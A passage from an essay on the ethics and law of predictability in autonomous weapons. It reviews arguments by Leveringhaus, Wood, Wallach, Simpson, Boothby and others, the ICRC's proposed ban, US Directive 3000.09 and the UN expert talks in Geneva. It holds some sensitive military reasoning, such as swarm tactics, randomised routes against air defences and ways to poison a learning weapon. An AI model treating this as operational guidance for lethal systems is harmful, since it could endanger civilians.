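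The main exception to Leveringhaus's argument is an extremely remote environment. A submarine that hunts in an empty ocean may behave just as unpredictably as one in a busy strait, but there are no bystanders for it to kill by mistake. The argument is therefore about unpredictable outcomes, even though Leveringhaus usually applies the word "unpredictable" to the weapon's behaviour.

Leveringhaus also worries that people may be unable to regain control of a weapon after launching it. Like a landmine, the weapon might remain dangerous after the war, but it would be much readier for combat.

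The ethical argument depends little on whether a weapon learns, as a strike in July 2026 shows. According to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to fly towards the area, and its onboard software reportedly chose what to attack. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* adds that the drone apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator, and that it was not adapting to battlefield data. The people who launched it could have known that civilians might be near whatever it chose, without foreseeing that it would choose the petrol station.

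If the attackers wanted to kill civilians, however, the weapon's unpredictability was not the main thing wrong with the attack. Help Net Security considers deliberate use against civilians the gravest danger of autonomous weapons, and a more predictable weapon would be better suited to such use.

### Limits on use instead of a blanket ban

Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2025) that unpredictability matters but does not rule out autonomous weapons as a class. Wood's test is whether a weapon is "predictable enough for a particular mission", so a less predictable weapon will pass for fewer missions. This extends Wood's earlier argument that reliability depends on the task, the place and the user.

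*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* considers drones clearing an enemy trench system within narrow limits of area and time. An army may shell the same trenches without anyone judging each shell separately, so Wood sees no need for a person to approve each drone attack. Nobody can predict which way a drone will turn, but only soldiers are in the trenches. A drone might fail to detect that some of them are wounded or trying to surrender, but shells have no means of detecting this.

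Wood and Leveringhaus disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both would allow some autonomous weapons in places without civilians. Leveringhaus thinks such places are exceptional, whereas Wood thinks nearly every military operation includes some. Their disagreement is mostly about where armies fight and how well they can keep civilians out, which are factual questions.

Wood's argument succeeds against the view that unpredictability makes every use of an autonomous weapon wrong, but it is less effective against people who want a ban because they expect armies to misjudge which uses are safe. A mine in a fenced and guarded field may never hurt a civilian, but many states have banned anti-personnel mines anyway because armies so often laid them elsewhere. To answer the second objection, Wood would need evidence about how commanders actually use autonomous weapons, not just examples of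 how they could use them well.

### Destructive power

Wallach urged states at the UN weapons talks in 2016 to consider how much damage an unpredictable weapon could do. He regards autonomous weapons as complex adaptive systems, which occasionally do things nobody expected. Sometimes the cause is human error, a design flaw, or a rare event that people never considered or whose odds they misjudged. "Normal accidents" can also happen when nobody does anything wrong. Testing may reveal some of these problems, but each repair or new feature can change the system's behaviour and so requires more testing. Wallach thought it impossible to retest a system that is constantly learning, and foolhardy to deploy one.

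Wallach measured risk with a common formula:

risk = probability of a bad event × its consequences

Suppose an autonomous robot with a machine gun has a one-in-1,000 chance on each mission of malfunctioning and killing ten people. An autonomous submarine has a one-in-a-million chance on each patrol of launching a nuclear missile that kills 100,000. The expected number of deaths is:

robot: 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 per mission

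submarine: 0.000001 × 100,000 = 0.1 per patrol

The submarine malfunctions a thousand times less often but is ten times as dangerous. Wallach therefore wanted states to prohibit autonomous ballistic missiles and autonomous submarines that can launch nuclear warheads, and argued for a broad prohibition with perhaps a few exceptions.

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reports that experts at a meeting disagreed about this approach. Some considered destructive power important, but others pointed out that a relatively weak weapon, such as an autonomous machine gun, can still kill many people. The same figures support the second view if armies use the weak weapon often. An army that sends out its robots a thousand times for every submarine patrol should expect the robots to kill ten people by mistake, a hundred times as many as the submarine.

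The ICRC adds that few people would want autonomous nuclear weapons even if they were extremely predictable and reliable. One reason may be that nobody could establish such a low failure rate by testing. By the 3/n rule, it would take three million patrols without an accidental launch to show that the submarine's rate is below one in a million. People may also believe that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, however small the risk of a malfunction.

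In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues combine predictability with many other factors, including the weapon's payload and range, who is exposed to it, how easily they can get away, and whether its users can switch it off remotely. They treat predictability as a matter of degree, and think that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual impact is negligible. They also consider how good the evidence behind each estimate is. This usefully adds to Wallach's formula, because an estimate of "one in a million" may be based on long experience or a guess.

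### Due care

Just war theorists commonly allow attacks that kill civilians as a side effect, but only under certain conditions. In the philosopher Michael Walzer's version, which Leveringhaus summarises, the attackers must not intend the deaths or use them as a means to their goal, the harm must not be excessive compared with the good the attack achieves, and the attackers must take "due care" to spare civilians. Bombing a munitions factory may meet these conditions even if some people living nearby die, but bombing their homes to frighten the enemy into surrendering does not, because it uses the harm to civilians as a means.

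An unpredictable weapon makes it harder to take due care. A commander who has no idea how many civilians an attack will kill cannot weigh their deaths against the benefits or tell whether waiting until night would save anyone. Wood cites Blanchard and Taddeo's *Predictability, Distinction & Due Care in the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) as a source of the objection that unpredictable features can make using an autonomous weapon inherently indiscriminate.

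Wood replies with a hypothetical attack on an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, work in the building, and a few dozen people work in the office block next door. The command centre is so important that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the building and may damage the office block, or send a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone will kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

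Wood considers a commander who can attack a command centre with a bomb or a drone. The commander knows that civilians will die either way, but fewer will die if the commander uses the drone. A critic may object that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood answers that the commander is attacking the command centre in both cases, and that a bomb is even worse at telling civilians from soldiers. Wood concludes that choosing the bomb would be wrong and illegal.

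The drone's advantage does not depend on anyone predicting its behaviour accurately. As long as it stays in the building, it cannot kill more civilians than the bomb would, even if it shoots everyone it meets. What the commander has to know is that it will stay inside. Suppose the bomb would kill eight civilians and the drone four, but the drone would kill another 40 if it got into the office block. Ignoring the bomb's own small risk to the office block, the drone is better on average if its chance of getting out is less than one in ten:

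4 + 40p < 8, so p < 0.1

Even if that chance were halved, it would still have a one-in-20 chance of killing 44 civilians, more than twice the number that would be proportionate. The commander therefore needs strong evidence about the limit on the drone's movements, but much less evidence about how it recognises mops.

This also helps to answer a question from the ICRC's Laurent Gisel, quoted in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, about how anyone can limit a weapon they cannot predict. People can sometimes limit it with walls, a small battery or a few rounds of ammunition. But they cannot rely on a limit that the weapon has to recognise for itself if they do not trust it to do so.

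### Intention and consequences

In its 2018 report, the ICRC describes predictability and reliability as ways of connecting what a person intends with what an attack does. The connection is weaker with an autonomous weapon, whose user chooses only a type of target, an area and a period of time. It weakens further as the area and the period grow. The ICRC thinks a weapon that kept learning after its tests would effectively break the connection.

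Some soldiers have a similar concern. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that a senior American special operations officer wants troops to be careful that AI "will deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

According to the ICRC, a weak connection also makes an attack harder to justify afterwards. People can explain that a weapon struck a vehicle because the vehicle matched the target profile, but they may be unable to give a moral reason for attacking it in those circumstances.

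Wood's example of the command centre does not fully answer this concern, because the commander has chosen the building. The drone has some freedom inside the building but is otherwise much like a guided bomb. The ICRC is more worried about weapons that search a wide area for anything that fits a description. A commander who sent the same drone to look for command centres throughout the city would not know which buildings it would enter, how many civilians worked in them, or whether any civilian deaths would be proportionate.

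### Fewer civilian deaths

The main moral argument for autonomous weapons is that they might follow the rules of war more strictly than soldiers and kill fewer people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made an influential case for this in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, he considers humans notoriously unreliable and thinks they commit war crimes with frightening frequency. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that robots might make wars less bad if they reduced such crimes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a stronger view, that restricting the weapons becomes morally problematic if they would kill fewer innocent people.

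On this view, foreseeing a machine's particular actions has no value in itself. Suppose soldiers would kill 30 civilians while capturing a town, and autonomous weapons would kill 10 in ways nobody could foresee. Using soldiers would make it easier to foresee how civilians would die, but it would kill 20 more of them.

Filler argues that refusing to use a better weapon can be wrong. Philosophers speak of "dirty hands" when a leader does something terrible to prevent a greater evil and remains morally tainted by it. Filler thinks commanders can also dirty their hands by abstaining. In Filler's view, a commander accepts avoidable deaths to feel innocent if they choose a predictable human process over an AI system that is less proven but more precise and tightly constrained.

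Yet Filler also writes that nobody can ethically use a system that they cannot reliably understand in its setting, and that a simple, predictable system may be better than an advanced but inscrutable one. These claims are compatible if the commander knows enough about the AI system's effects to be confident that it will kill fewer civilians. But the commander may not have that confidence in a "less proven" system. Suppose human crews kill a civilian in three strikes out of 100, and a new drone has made 50 strikes without killing any. By the 3/n rule, the drone's true rate could still be as high as six in 100. It would need about 100 strikes without a civilian death to show that it is no worse than the crews, and more to show that it is better.

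A commander does not always need that much evidence to act. If the drone's design and early results both suggest it is safer, using it may be the better choice. But that choice could still turn out badly for civilians, so it is a weak basis for accusing someone who declines to use the drone of having dirty hands.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* responds to the argument that autonomous weapons would cause fewer deaths by objecting that current AI systems are worryingly unpredictable. This objection is effective only if the unpredictability extends to how many people the weapons will kill, and not just to how they will behave. The ICRC makes the more precise point that claims of lower risk to civilians remain contentious without supporting evidence and depend heavily on context. People made the same claims for remotely piloted drones, whose precision does not protect civilians if the information about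 the target is wrong.

A full count of deaths would also include those in wars that would not otherwise have happened. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems instead of troops. If the weapons reduced civilian deaths per war by a third but made wars 50 per cent more common, total civilian deaths would not change. Leveringhaus doubts that anyone can show that a weapon makes wars more common, since nobody can rerun history without it, and adds that some of the additional wars might be just. This uncertainty weakens the critics' case, but it also means supporters cannot be sure that the weapons would save lives overall.

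### The comparison with human soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons often point out that human soldiers are unpredictable too. Some panic, disobey orders or murder prisoners, and their commanders seldom know in advance who will. If unpredictability makes deploying a machine reckless, deploying an army might seem equally reckless. Leveringhaus gives three answers to this argument.

One answer is that machines will not replace soldiers in the same jobs. If autonomous weapons attack tanks while soldiers still do the jobs that require telling combatants from civilians, the soldiers can make the same mistakes and commit the same crimes as before, and the machines' mistakes are added to theirs. This answer is good when an army adds autonomous weapons to an unchanged force, but weaker in Wood's example, where the drone replaces a bomb that would have killed more people.

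Leveringhaus also argues that autonomous weapons using 2022 technology were unlikely to perform better than people. Further evidence could overturn this conclusion. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but no similar record exists for weapons that select targets where civilians are present.

Finally, a fully armed weapon system, such as an autonomous warplane, can do much more damage than a single soldier. A small drone with one gun cannot, but it may be one of thousands with the same software, and, like Waymo's cars, they may all make the same mistake.

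The comparison also assumes that unpredictability in soldiers is bad, but a more predictable officer than Stanislav Petrov might have started a nuclear war. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* describes how Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to report the alert as a confirmed attack, but he refused because he thought a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

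Leveringhaus's "Argument from Human Agency" gives a general reason to value people like Petrov. A soldier who feels pity or mercy can refuse to kill, even when killing would be lawful. An autonomous weapon that has found its target will carry out its program, so using one removes the chance that somebody will change their mind. But armies cannot count on somebody changing their mind. Petrov said his superiors were lucky that he was on shift that night.

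### Less predictable drones in a more dependable swarm

Trusilo, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, argues that unpredictability at one level can increase reliability at another. A swarm of drones may show "emergent behaviour" that arises from interactions among its members, as when ants dig a nest. If each drone responds to the others and to the enemy, its movements become harder to predict, but the swarm may become harder to stop.

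Suppose an army sends ten drones to destroy a radar, and one hit is enough. If all ten follow the same planned route, there is a 60 per cent chance that the route is undefended and they all get through. Otherwise, the enemy shoots them all down. If each drone finds its own way, it has only a 30 per cent chance of getting through, but the results are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

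1 − 0.7^10 = 0.97

Each drone has become less predictable and less likely to arrive, but the mission has become much more dependable. Trusilo concludes that people must decide at which level to assess a system before they can say whether it is predictable or reliable enough.

A commander worried about civilians also has to consider the swarm's possible mistakes. If each of the ten drones has an independent 1 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle by mistake, the chance that at least one will do so is nearly 10 per cent. Using more drones makes both success and a mistake more likely, because either takes only one drone. It is therefore reasonable to assess the swarm as a whole when predicting whether the radar will survive, but someone still has to assess what each drone might do to the people beneath it.

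### Unpredictable brilliance

Simpson argues that part of the military value of AI will come from the decisions that people find hardest to accept. Move 37, which helped AlphaGo win, looked like a mistake to experts. An AI system advising a military headquarters might likewise recommend plans that no commander would choose, and these may be the plans that surprise and defeat the enemy.

For example, an AI system might recommend sending tanks into a town. Commanders normally send infantry on foot, because enemy soldiers hiding in buildings can easily destroy tanks at close range. Simpson attributes a significant proportion of Russia's casualties in the first year of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine to using armoured vehicles in the wrong terrain. The system may have calculated that there are hardly any enemy soldiers in the town, and that the tanks can seize a vital bridge before the enemy finishes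 fortifying it. But it may not show the commander this reasoning.

The commander can follow their own judgement and give up a possibly decisive advantage, or trust a recommendation that they cannot check. They can defend rejecting it by the accepted principles of their profession. Accepting it will expose some soldiers to more danger than those principles would allow, and nobody might be able to explain the reason to them.

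This problem arises even with a human in the loop. No tank moves until the commander gives the order, and the commander knows exactly what the AI system is proposing. In that sense, the system's behaviour is completely predictable once it has made the recommendation. But the commander cannot foresee whether the plan will work, and the power to approve or reject it is of limited use without a good way to tell a brilliant plan from a disastrous one.

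The system's record may not help much. Suppose that its last 100 plans included 90 ordinary ones, which all succeeded, and ten surprising ones, of which only five did. A commander who relies on the overall success rate of 95% will trust the next surprising plan far too much. Rejecting every surprising plan would avoid this mistake, but would leave only plans that the commander might have thought of without the system.

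Simpson gives other reasons for caution about track records. An army does not fight its real enemy in training, and the real enemy changes its tactics during a war. Even after a battle, nobody can know how the rejected plan would have turned out. A surprising recommendation may simply be an error. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that language models used to support military decisions invent information and find patterns that do not exist, although thorough evaluation can make them more predictable.

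Speed can also make human approval nearly meaningless. Simpson imagines a ship's defences having to destroy 1,000 drones in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the firing. The operator is in the loop but has no time to make an informed decision, and Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to blame them for mistakes. Real operations are slower: according to Homeland Security News Wire, American forces claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran in early 2026, with help from AI systems. That is about one target every 86 seconds, although many people can share the work of checking the targets.

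Simpson does not reject such systems on these grounds, but thinks responsibility would move from commanders to the people and institutions that test, approve and regulate them. If an army knows that an AI system's plans are more likely to achieve the army's objectives with less danger to soldiers and civilians, Simpson thinks its commanders have a duty to follow them. Patients may choose a treatment with a lower chance of success because a doctor can explain it, since they risk only their own lives, but a commander who insists on an explanation risks other people's lives.

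Filler would object that a commander who accepts a recommendation without questioning it has surrendered their judgement, as if they had ordered an attack based on an unverified report. Both views are partly right, because the commander can check only some parts of a plan. They may be unable to judge whether the tanks will reach the bridge in time, but they can find out whether families are still living in the town. Simpson's duty to follow better advice is plausible only if somebody has checked what the plan would do to those families, since a system designed to win battles may not have taken them into account.

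### Surprising the enemy without surprising one's own side

An army would prefer weapons that only its enemy finds unpredictable. This is fairly easy to arrange when the uncertainty comes from random choice. Suppose a drone can approach its target through a northern or a southern valley, and the enemy has one air defence battery, which destroys 80 per cent of the drones that pass it. If the drones always take the northern valley, the enemy will put the battery there and destroy 80 per cent of them. If the commander tosses a coin before each flight, the enemy can do no better than guess, and will destroy 40 per cent. The commander can look at the coin and tell friendly troops which valley to avoid.

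If the drone decides what to do after launch in response to what it finds, the commander cannot know its route without knowing where the enemy's battery is. But they can still know the limits on where it can go. If neither valley contains civilians, the commander can tolerate not knowing which one the drone will choose. Limits have a military disadvantage, because an enemy who discovers them can shelter outside them.

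A surprising plan from a headquarters AI system falls between these cases. It may surprise enemy officers because they have learned much the same principles as the commander. The commander can read the plan before carrying it out, so they need not be surprised by what their own forces do, even if they do not understand why it should work. They cannot check beforehand what a weapon will do once it is out of contact. Homeland Security News Wire says that in June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer described ten drones that had lost their communications link and used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. Until the link returned, the drones' own side could have known only where it had sent them and what they were supposed to look for.

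An enemy may be able to predict a weapon's behaviour better than the army that uses it. Homeland Security News Wire warns that an enemy could use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what a learning weapon observes. For example, soldiers who kept leaving dummy tanks beside ambulances might teach a drone to attack ambulances, and its owners would not know until it attacked one. Freezing the model prevents this but makes the weapon easier for an enemy to study, because anyone who captures one can test it for as long as they like and the results will apply to every other copy.

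### Arguments that test results could defeat

The ICRC divides objections to autonomous weapons into those that depend on the limits of technology and those that would apply however good the technology became. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, draws a similar distinction between opposition that depends on expected results, such as the number of civilians harmed, and "principled opposition". It measured principled opposition by asking people whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable.

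Some arguments do not fit neatly into either group, because nobody could obtain the test results that would settle them.

| Argument | Effect of better test results |
|---|---|
| Deploying the weapons is reckless | Would defeat it for the conditions that the tests covered |
| Commanders cannot take due care | Would largely defeat it, by giving commanders an estimate of the harm |
| Powerful weapons are too risky | Could defeat it for small weapons, but no feasible test could do so for nuclear ones |
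| Weapons that learn in service are too risky | Little, because the results would soon be out of date |
| Commanders cannot check brilliant plans | Would weaken it until the enemy changed tactics |
| The weapons would kill fewer civilians | Would support it, while bad results would defeat it |
| Governments may aim the weapons at civilians | None |
| A machine's choice to kill violates human dignity | None |

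People who make the dignity argument hold that how someone dies matters, as well as whether they die. In their view, a machine that selects a person as a target treats that person as an object, even if the person is a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill. The ICRC accepts that a weapon could be highly predictable and reliable in attacking combatants and still be open to this objection.

Leveringhaus doubts that the dignity objection identifies a problem specific to autonomous weapons. Someone who fires a mortar at enemy positions does not choose which soldier will die, and whoever dies was simply in the wrong place. If this does not violate the soldier's dignity, it is hard to see why a machine's choice between three enemy soldiers would. Critics might answer that the person firing the mortar at least understands what it means to lose a life. Leveringhaus replies that bomber pilots flying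 at 15,000 feet over Kosovo, who never saw their targets, were probably not thinking mainly about the value of human life.

*Handle With Care* (2023) argues that perfect obedience to the law is compatible with wrongful killing on a massive scale, because the law permits soldiers to harm people who have a moral right not to be harmed. For example, an army that invaded a peaceful neighbour could use weapons that never hit an unlawful target and still wrong every defender it killed.

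Evidence matters more to Leveringhaus's argument about human agency. Leveringhaus accepts that saving enough lives could justify losing the chance that a human attacker would show mercy, because enemy soldiers have no right to that mercy. The people who want to use the weapons would have to show that they would save many lives. Good test results could therefore outweigh this objection without refuting it, since something of value would still be lost whenever a machine fired at someone a person might have spared.

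## Predictability in law and treaty talks

Armies have legal duties whether or not they accept the ethical arguments, and some of these duties depend on what people can know about a weapon before they use it. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits indiscriminate attacks in Article 51 and requires states to review new weapons in Article 36. The United States and Türkiye are among the states that have not joined, although the American military was reviewing the legality of its weapons before the protocol existed.

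### Effects that nobody can limit

Under Article 51(4), an attack is indiscriminate if it is likely to strike soldiers and civilians without distinction for any of these reasons:

- The attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective.
- They use a weapon or method that nobody can direct at one.
- They use a weapon or method whose effects "cannot be limited" as the protocol requires.

Nothing in this list concerns how a weapon works. A scientist might know every gene of a bacterium and still be unable to confine an epidemic to enemy soldiers. Lawyers regard biological weapons as unlawful in themselves, whereas a rifle is a lawful weapon that someone can use unlawfully, for example by shooting a civilian. Many autonomous weapons are more like the rifle. The boat that torpedoes every ship over 100 metres long would be indiscriminate in a busy strait, but not in one that only the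 enemy navy uses.

Limiting an effect is different from predicting it. If an army blew up a dam, engineers might predict exactly which villages the water would reach, but nobody could confine the water to military targets. A drone with a ten-minute battery over an empty desert has limited effects even if nobody can predict its path. To rely on that limit, the commander still has to predict that the battery will run out before the drone reaches a town.

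Article 51 also covers attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm, so a commander needs to estimate the harm, as the moral duty of due care requires. If the drone in the command-centre example had a one-in-20 chance of getting into the office block, it would kill six civilians on average, well below the limit of 20, but one attack in 20 would kill 44. The article does not specify which figure the commander should use.

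### Reviews of a fixed weapon

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty sets out no procedure for this review, and outsiders know of only a handful of states that carry out these reviews.

In a legal review, lawyers predict how a weapon will perform before the state has used it in war. Their predictions about rifles are fairly reliable, because a rifle made next year will work like the one they examined. They normally consider a rifle's general effects, such as the wounds its bullets cause, and leave the soldier to decide whom to shoot. If a weapon selects its own targets, they must also assess how well it distinguishes lawful targets from unlawful ones.

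There is no agreed standard for how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged soldiers by whether they had a "reasonable belief" that it was, and at least two states require "reasonable certainty". Software has no beliefs, so reviewers would have to replace these phrases with something they can test, such as an error rate. Some lawyers would require a weapon to do at least as well as a trained human operator. If operators misidentified one vehicle in 200, then by the 3/n rule the weapon would need about 600 trials without a mistake to show that it was no worse.

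### Learning after the review

A weapon that learns in service can pass its legal review and be following a different rule within days. In principle, lawyers could examine the learning procedure and decide in advance whether every rule the weapon might learn would be lawful. But they would have to foresee what the weapon will encounter, including the enemy's tricks, and how each experience will change it. This is probably feasible only for weapons whose learning is tightly limited.

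Many lawyers therefore propose repeating the review while the weapon is in service. States that carry out reviews generally treat a modified weapon as new if the modification could affect its legality, and they could treat changes that a weapon makes to itself in the same way. However, Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, and a review comes too late if it finds unlawful behaviour a month after the weapon learned it. Each review therefore has to cover both what the weapon does now and everything it might reasonably be expected to learn before the next review.

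Suppose a drone fires only when civilians are at least 200 metres from its target, and reviewers decide that firing with civilians closer than 150 metres would be unlawful. The software can shorten the distance by at most 5 metres a day. The longest safe interval between reviews is:

(200 − 150) / 5 = 10 days

With monthly reviews, the drone might fire unlawfully for up to 20 days before anyone checked it.

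This calculation is possible only because the drone learns a single number and engineers have capped how fast it can change. The drone that destroyed a milk tanker had learned to treat any tanker under a tree as a target. Nobody could have said how far this rule was from the original one, or how many days the drone would take to learn it. For most of what a weapon might learn about targets, engineers would have to restrict the kinds of rule it can adopt as well as how fast it changes them.

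Some lawyers would save reviewers work by separating optimisation from modification. A gun that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle is optimising a task that reviewers have already approved, and it needs no new review if the change does not increase the danger to civilians. A gun that learns to fire when civilians are closer has been modified and does need a new review. The distinction is sensible, but somebody has to notice which kind of change has happened. For example, the drone's rule about trees would have looked like an improvement to anyone who counted only the fuel tankers the drone destroyed.

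Weapons that learn separately also take more work to review. If 500 drones each learn from their own experience, they become 500 different weapons to test. Testing each one 300 times, which is enough to support a claim that its error rate is below 1 per cent, would take 150,000 trials per round. Reviewers would also need access to the drones during a war. Researchers are working on weapons that report their own changes, which would help if the reports were complete.

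According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army soldiers who substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidate the original legal opinion, and the army's lawyers must review the weapon again. The article warns that this centralised process cannot keep pace with how fast soldiers now adapt weapons, as events in Ukraine show. The lawyers would find it even harder to keep up with changes that nobody chose.

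An army can avoid most of these problems by freezing the model, retraining it at home and reviewing each new version. But a frozen model can still do well in tests and badly in conditions the tests left out. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on data from many climates but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. If its developers keep adjusting it to do well in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics, and a legal review based on the European results would miss this.

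### Results that nobody can explain

In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. He then restates the question in terms of proportionality, for an attack process whose outcome nobody can predict and whose lawfulness nobody can determine reliably enough.

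Explaining a weapon's results and predicting them are separate problems. The drone that recognises military trucks by their mud gives fairly predictable results in the dry season, though they are unexplained. The torpedo boat's results are easy to explain but hard to predict. Article 51 requires armies to direct their attacks and limit the effects, but not to explain them. On this reading, a weapon that works by an unexplained process can be discriminating if the army has good evidence that it will strike only military targets where the army intends to use it.

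Boothby also asks whether test results can provide that evidence. A system might give the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, as the wolf classifier did when it relied on snow. He does not settle the question, but he thinks states will probably require different levels of trust for different uses. A decision to use nuclear weapons might require complete confidence, while other military uses of force would generally require high confidence.

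A reviewer considers only the circumstances in which the state intends to use a weapon, and has to advise again if these change. Boothby therefore wants testers to reproduce the kind, source and quantity of data that the system will receive, and the tasks it will perform. This would help with the truck drone if its testers thought to include rain. But he also says that testers need a complete list of the factors that can make a system go wrong, including bias, hacking and deception by the AI itself. Testers who did not know that the drone relied on mud would have had no reason to list wet roads.

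Boothby argues that when human decision-makers make mistakes, other people can identify, understand and learn from them, which may be impossible with an opaque system. This gives lawyers a reason to value explanations, even though Article 51 does not mention them. For example, an army that cannot find out why it hit a bus will struggle to show that it has taken precautions to prevent similar mistakes.

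Boothby thinks commanders may assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful within the limits the review sets. That puts most of the burden on the reviewers. Simpson similarly expects responsibility for AI-generated battle plans to move to the people who test and approve them.

### The Red Cross's proposed ban

The ICRC thinks existing law is not enough, and on 12 May 2021 it recommended that states adopt new binding rules, beginning with a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The ban would cover weapons designed or used so that their "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

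All three verbs apply to "effects", so the test follows the broad sense of predictability that the ICRC defined in 2019. It would cover the torpedo boat in an unknown strait, but not automatically every weapon that contains a neural network. The word "explained" does require some knowledge of the process, because people can hardly explain why a weapon struck a farm truck if they do not know that it was detecting mud.

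The word "sufficiently" causes most of the difficulty. The ICRC (2026) notes in a position paper that the user of any autonomous weapon is partly unsure what it will strike. The ICRC must regard some of this uncertainty as acceptable, because it also recommends rules for the autonomous weapons that would remain lawful. If any uncertainty about the target made a weapon unpredictable in the forbidden sense, the ban would cover every autonomous weapon.

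Those rules give an idea of how much. They include limiting weapons to targets that are military by nature, limiting the duration, area and scale of an attack, and using the weapons only where there are no civilians. If a weapon attacks only warships, for an hour, in a part of the ocean with no civilians, its user can't be sure which warship it will hit but may lawfully attack any of them.

The ICRC separately recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, no matter how predictable the weapons are. It did so partly for the ethical reasons behind the dignity argument.

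Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead propose extra oversight for weapons that need machine learning to function and use it to contribute to decisions about force, whether or not a human supervises them. They consider older weapons such as the Harpy predictable because their tracking functions are simple. Their proposal therefore mainly concerns the rule the machine follows, and would leave out the torpedo boat. The ICRC's test would include the boat but might leave out a learning weapon confined to an empty sea. A regulator worried about harm to bystanders has more reason to use the ICRC's test, while one worried about weapons that change after passing their reviews has more reason to use Simmons-Edler and colleagues' proposal.

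### The American standard

American policy focuses on whether autonomous weapons do what their users intend. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires enough testing to give confidence that the weapons will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments". They must also complete their attacks within limits of time and place "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else stop or ask an operator for further instructions. If machine learning changes how a system operates, the department must retest it.

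The United States took the same approach in a 2018 paper to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It argued that the key issue was ensuring that machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders". A weapon that does what its user intends also helps a law-abiding user obey the law.

The American standard and the ICRC's test give the same result in many cases. If the torpedo boat sinks a ferry, it has functioned exactly as anticipated but has not carried out the intention of a commander who wanted to sink destroyers. Both the standard and the test would rule out using it in that strait.

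The American and ICRC standards differ more over a weapon that searches a wide area. Suppose a commander intends to destroy any enemy tank within 50 kilometres, and the weapon reliably attacks only tanks. It carries out this intention whichever tank it finds. But the commander may not know whether a tank is in a field or beside a school, and so may not foresee the effects that matter most to the ICRC. The American standard can also cover these effects, since a commander may intend to spare the school, but only if someone has turned that intention into a limit the weapon can follow.

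A weapon can also meet a standard based on intention when the intention is unlawful. If a commander orders an attack on civilians, a weapon that carries it out exactly as intended meets the standard, so other rules have to forbid the attack. The ICRC's test has the same limit, because the effects of a massacre can be entirely predictable.

The American rule is a policy that the department can revise, whereas the ICRC wants a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that treaty restrictions, domestic law and the rules for buying and using these weapons will all depend to some degree on action by Congress.

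### How "predictable" left the Geneva text

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts worked on a set of elements that might form the basis of a future agreement.

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS limited unpredictability without using the words "predictable" or "reliable". The group provisionally agreed to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law of armed conflict requires. The people responsible for a weapon would also have to be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, for example by restricting the types of target and the number of attacks it could make by itself. States would have to make sure that people understood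 the weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, including through realistic simulations. They would also have to review any modification that significantly affected how it selects targets.

The disputed words were in the draft by the group's last session. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the debate on 2 September. Mexico welcomed the references to predictability, explainability and traceability as a basis for human control. Ukraine called the requirement common sense, because any responsible user would want a predictable and reliable weapon.

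Other states accepted the idea but wanted to qualify it. Australia pointed out that the terms have separate technical meanings. It proposed "adequately" predictable, meaning predictable enough to inform human judgement and keep the weapon's effects lawful. Singapore reported that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard a weapon would have to meet. Britain noted that none of the words had a distinct legal meaning. It also objected that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind an AI system's output, not to finding the person responsible.

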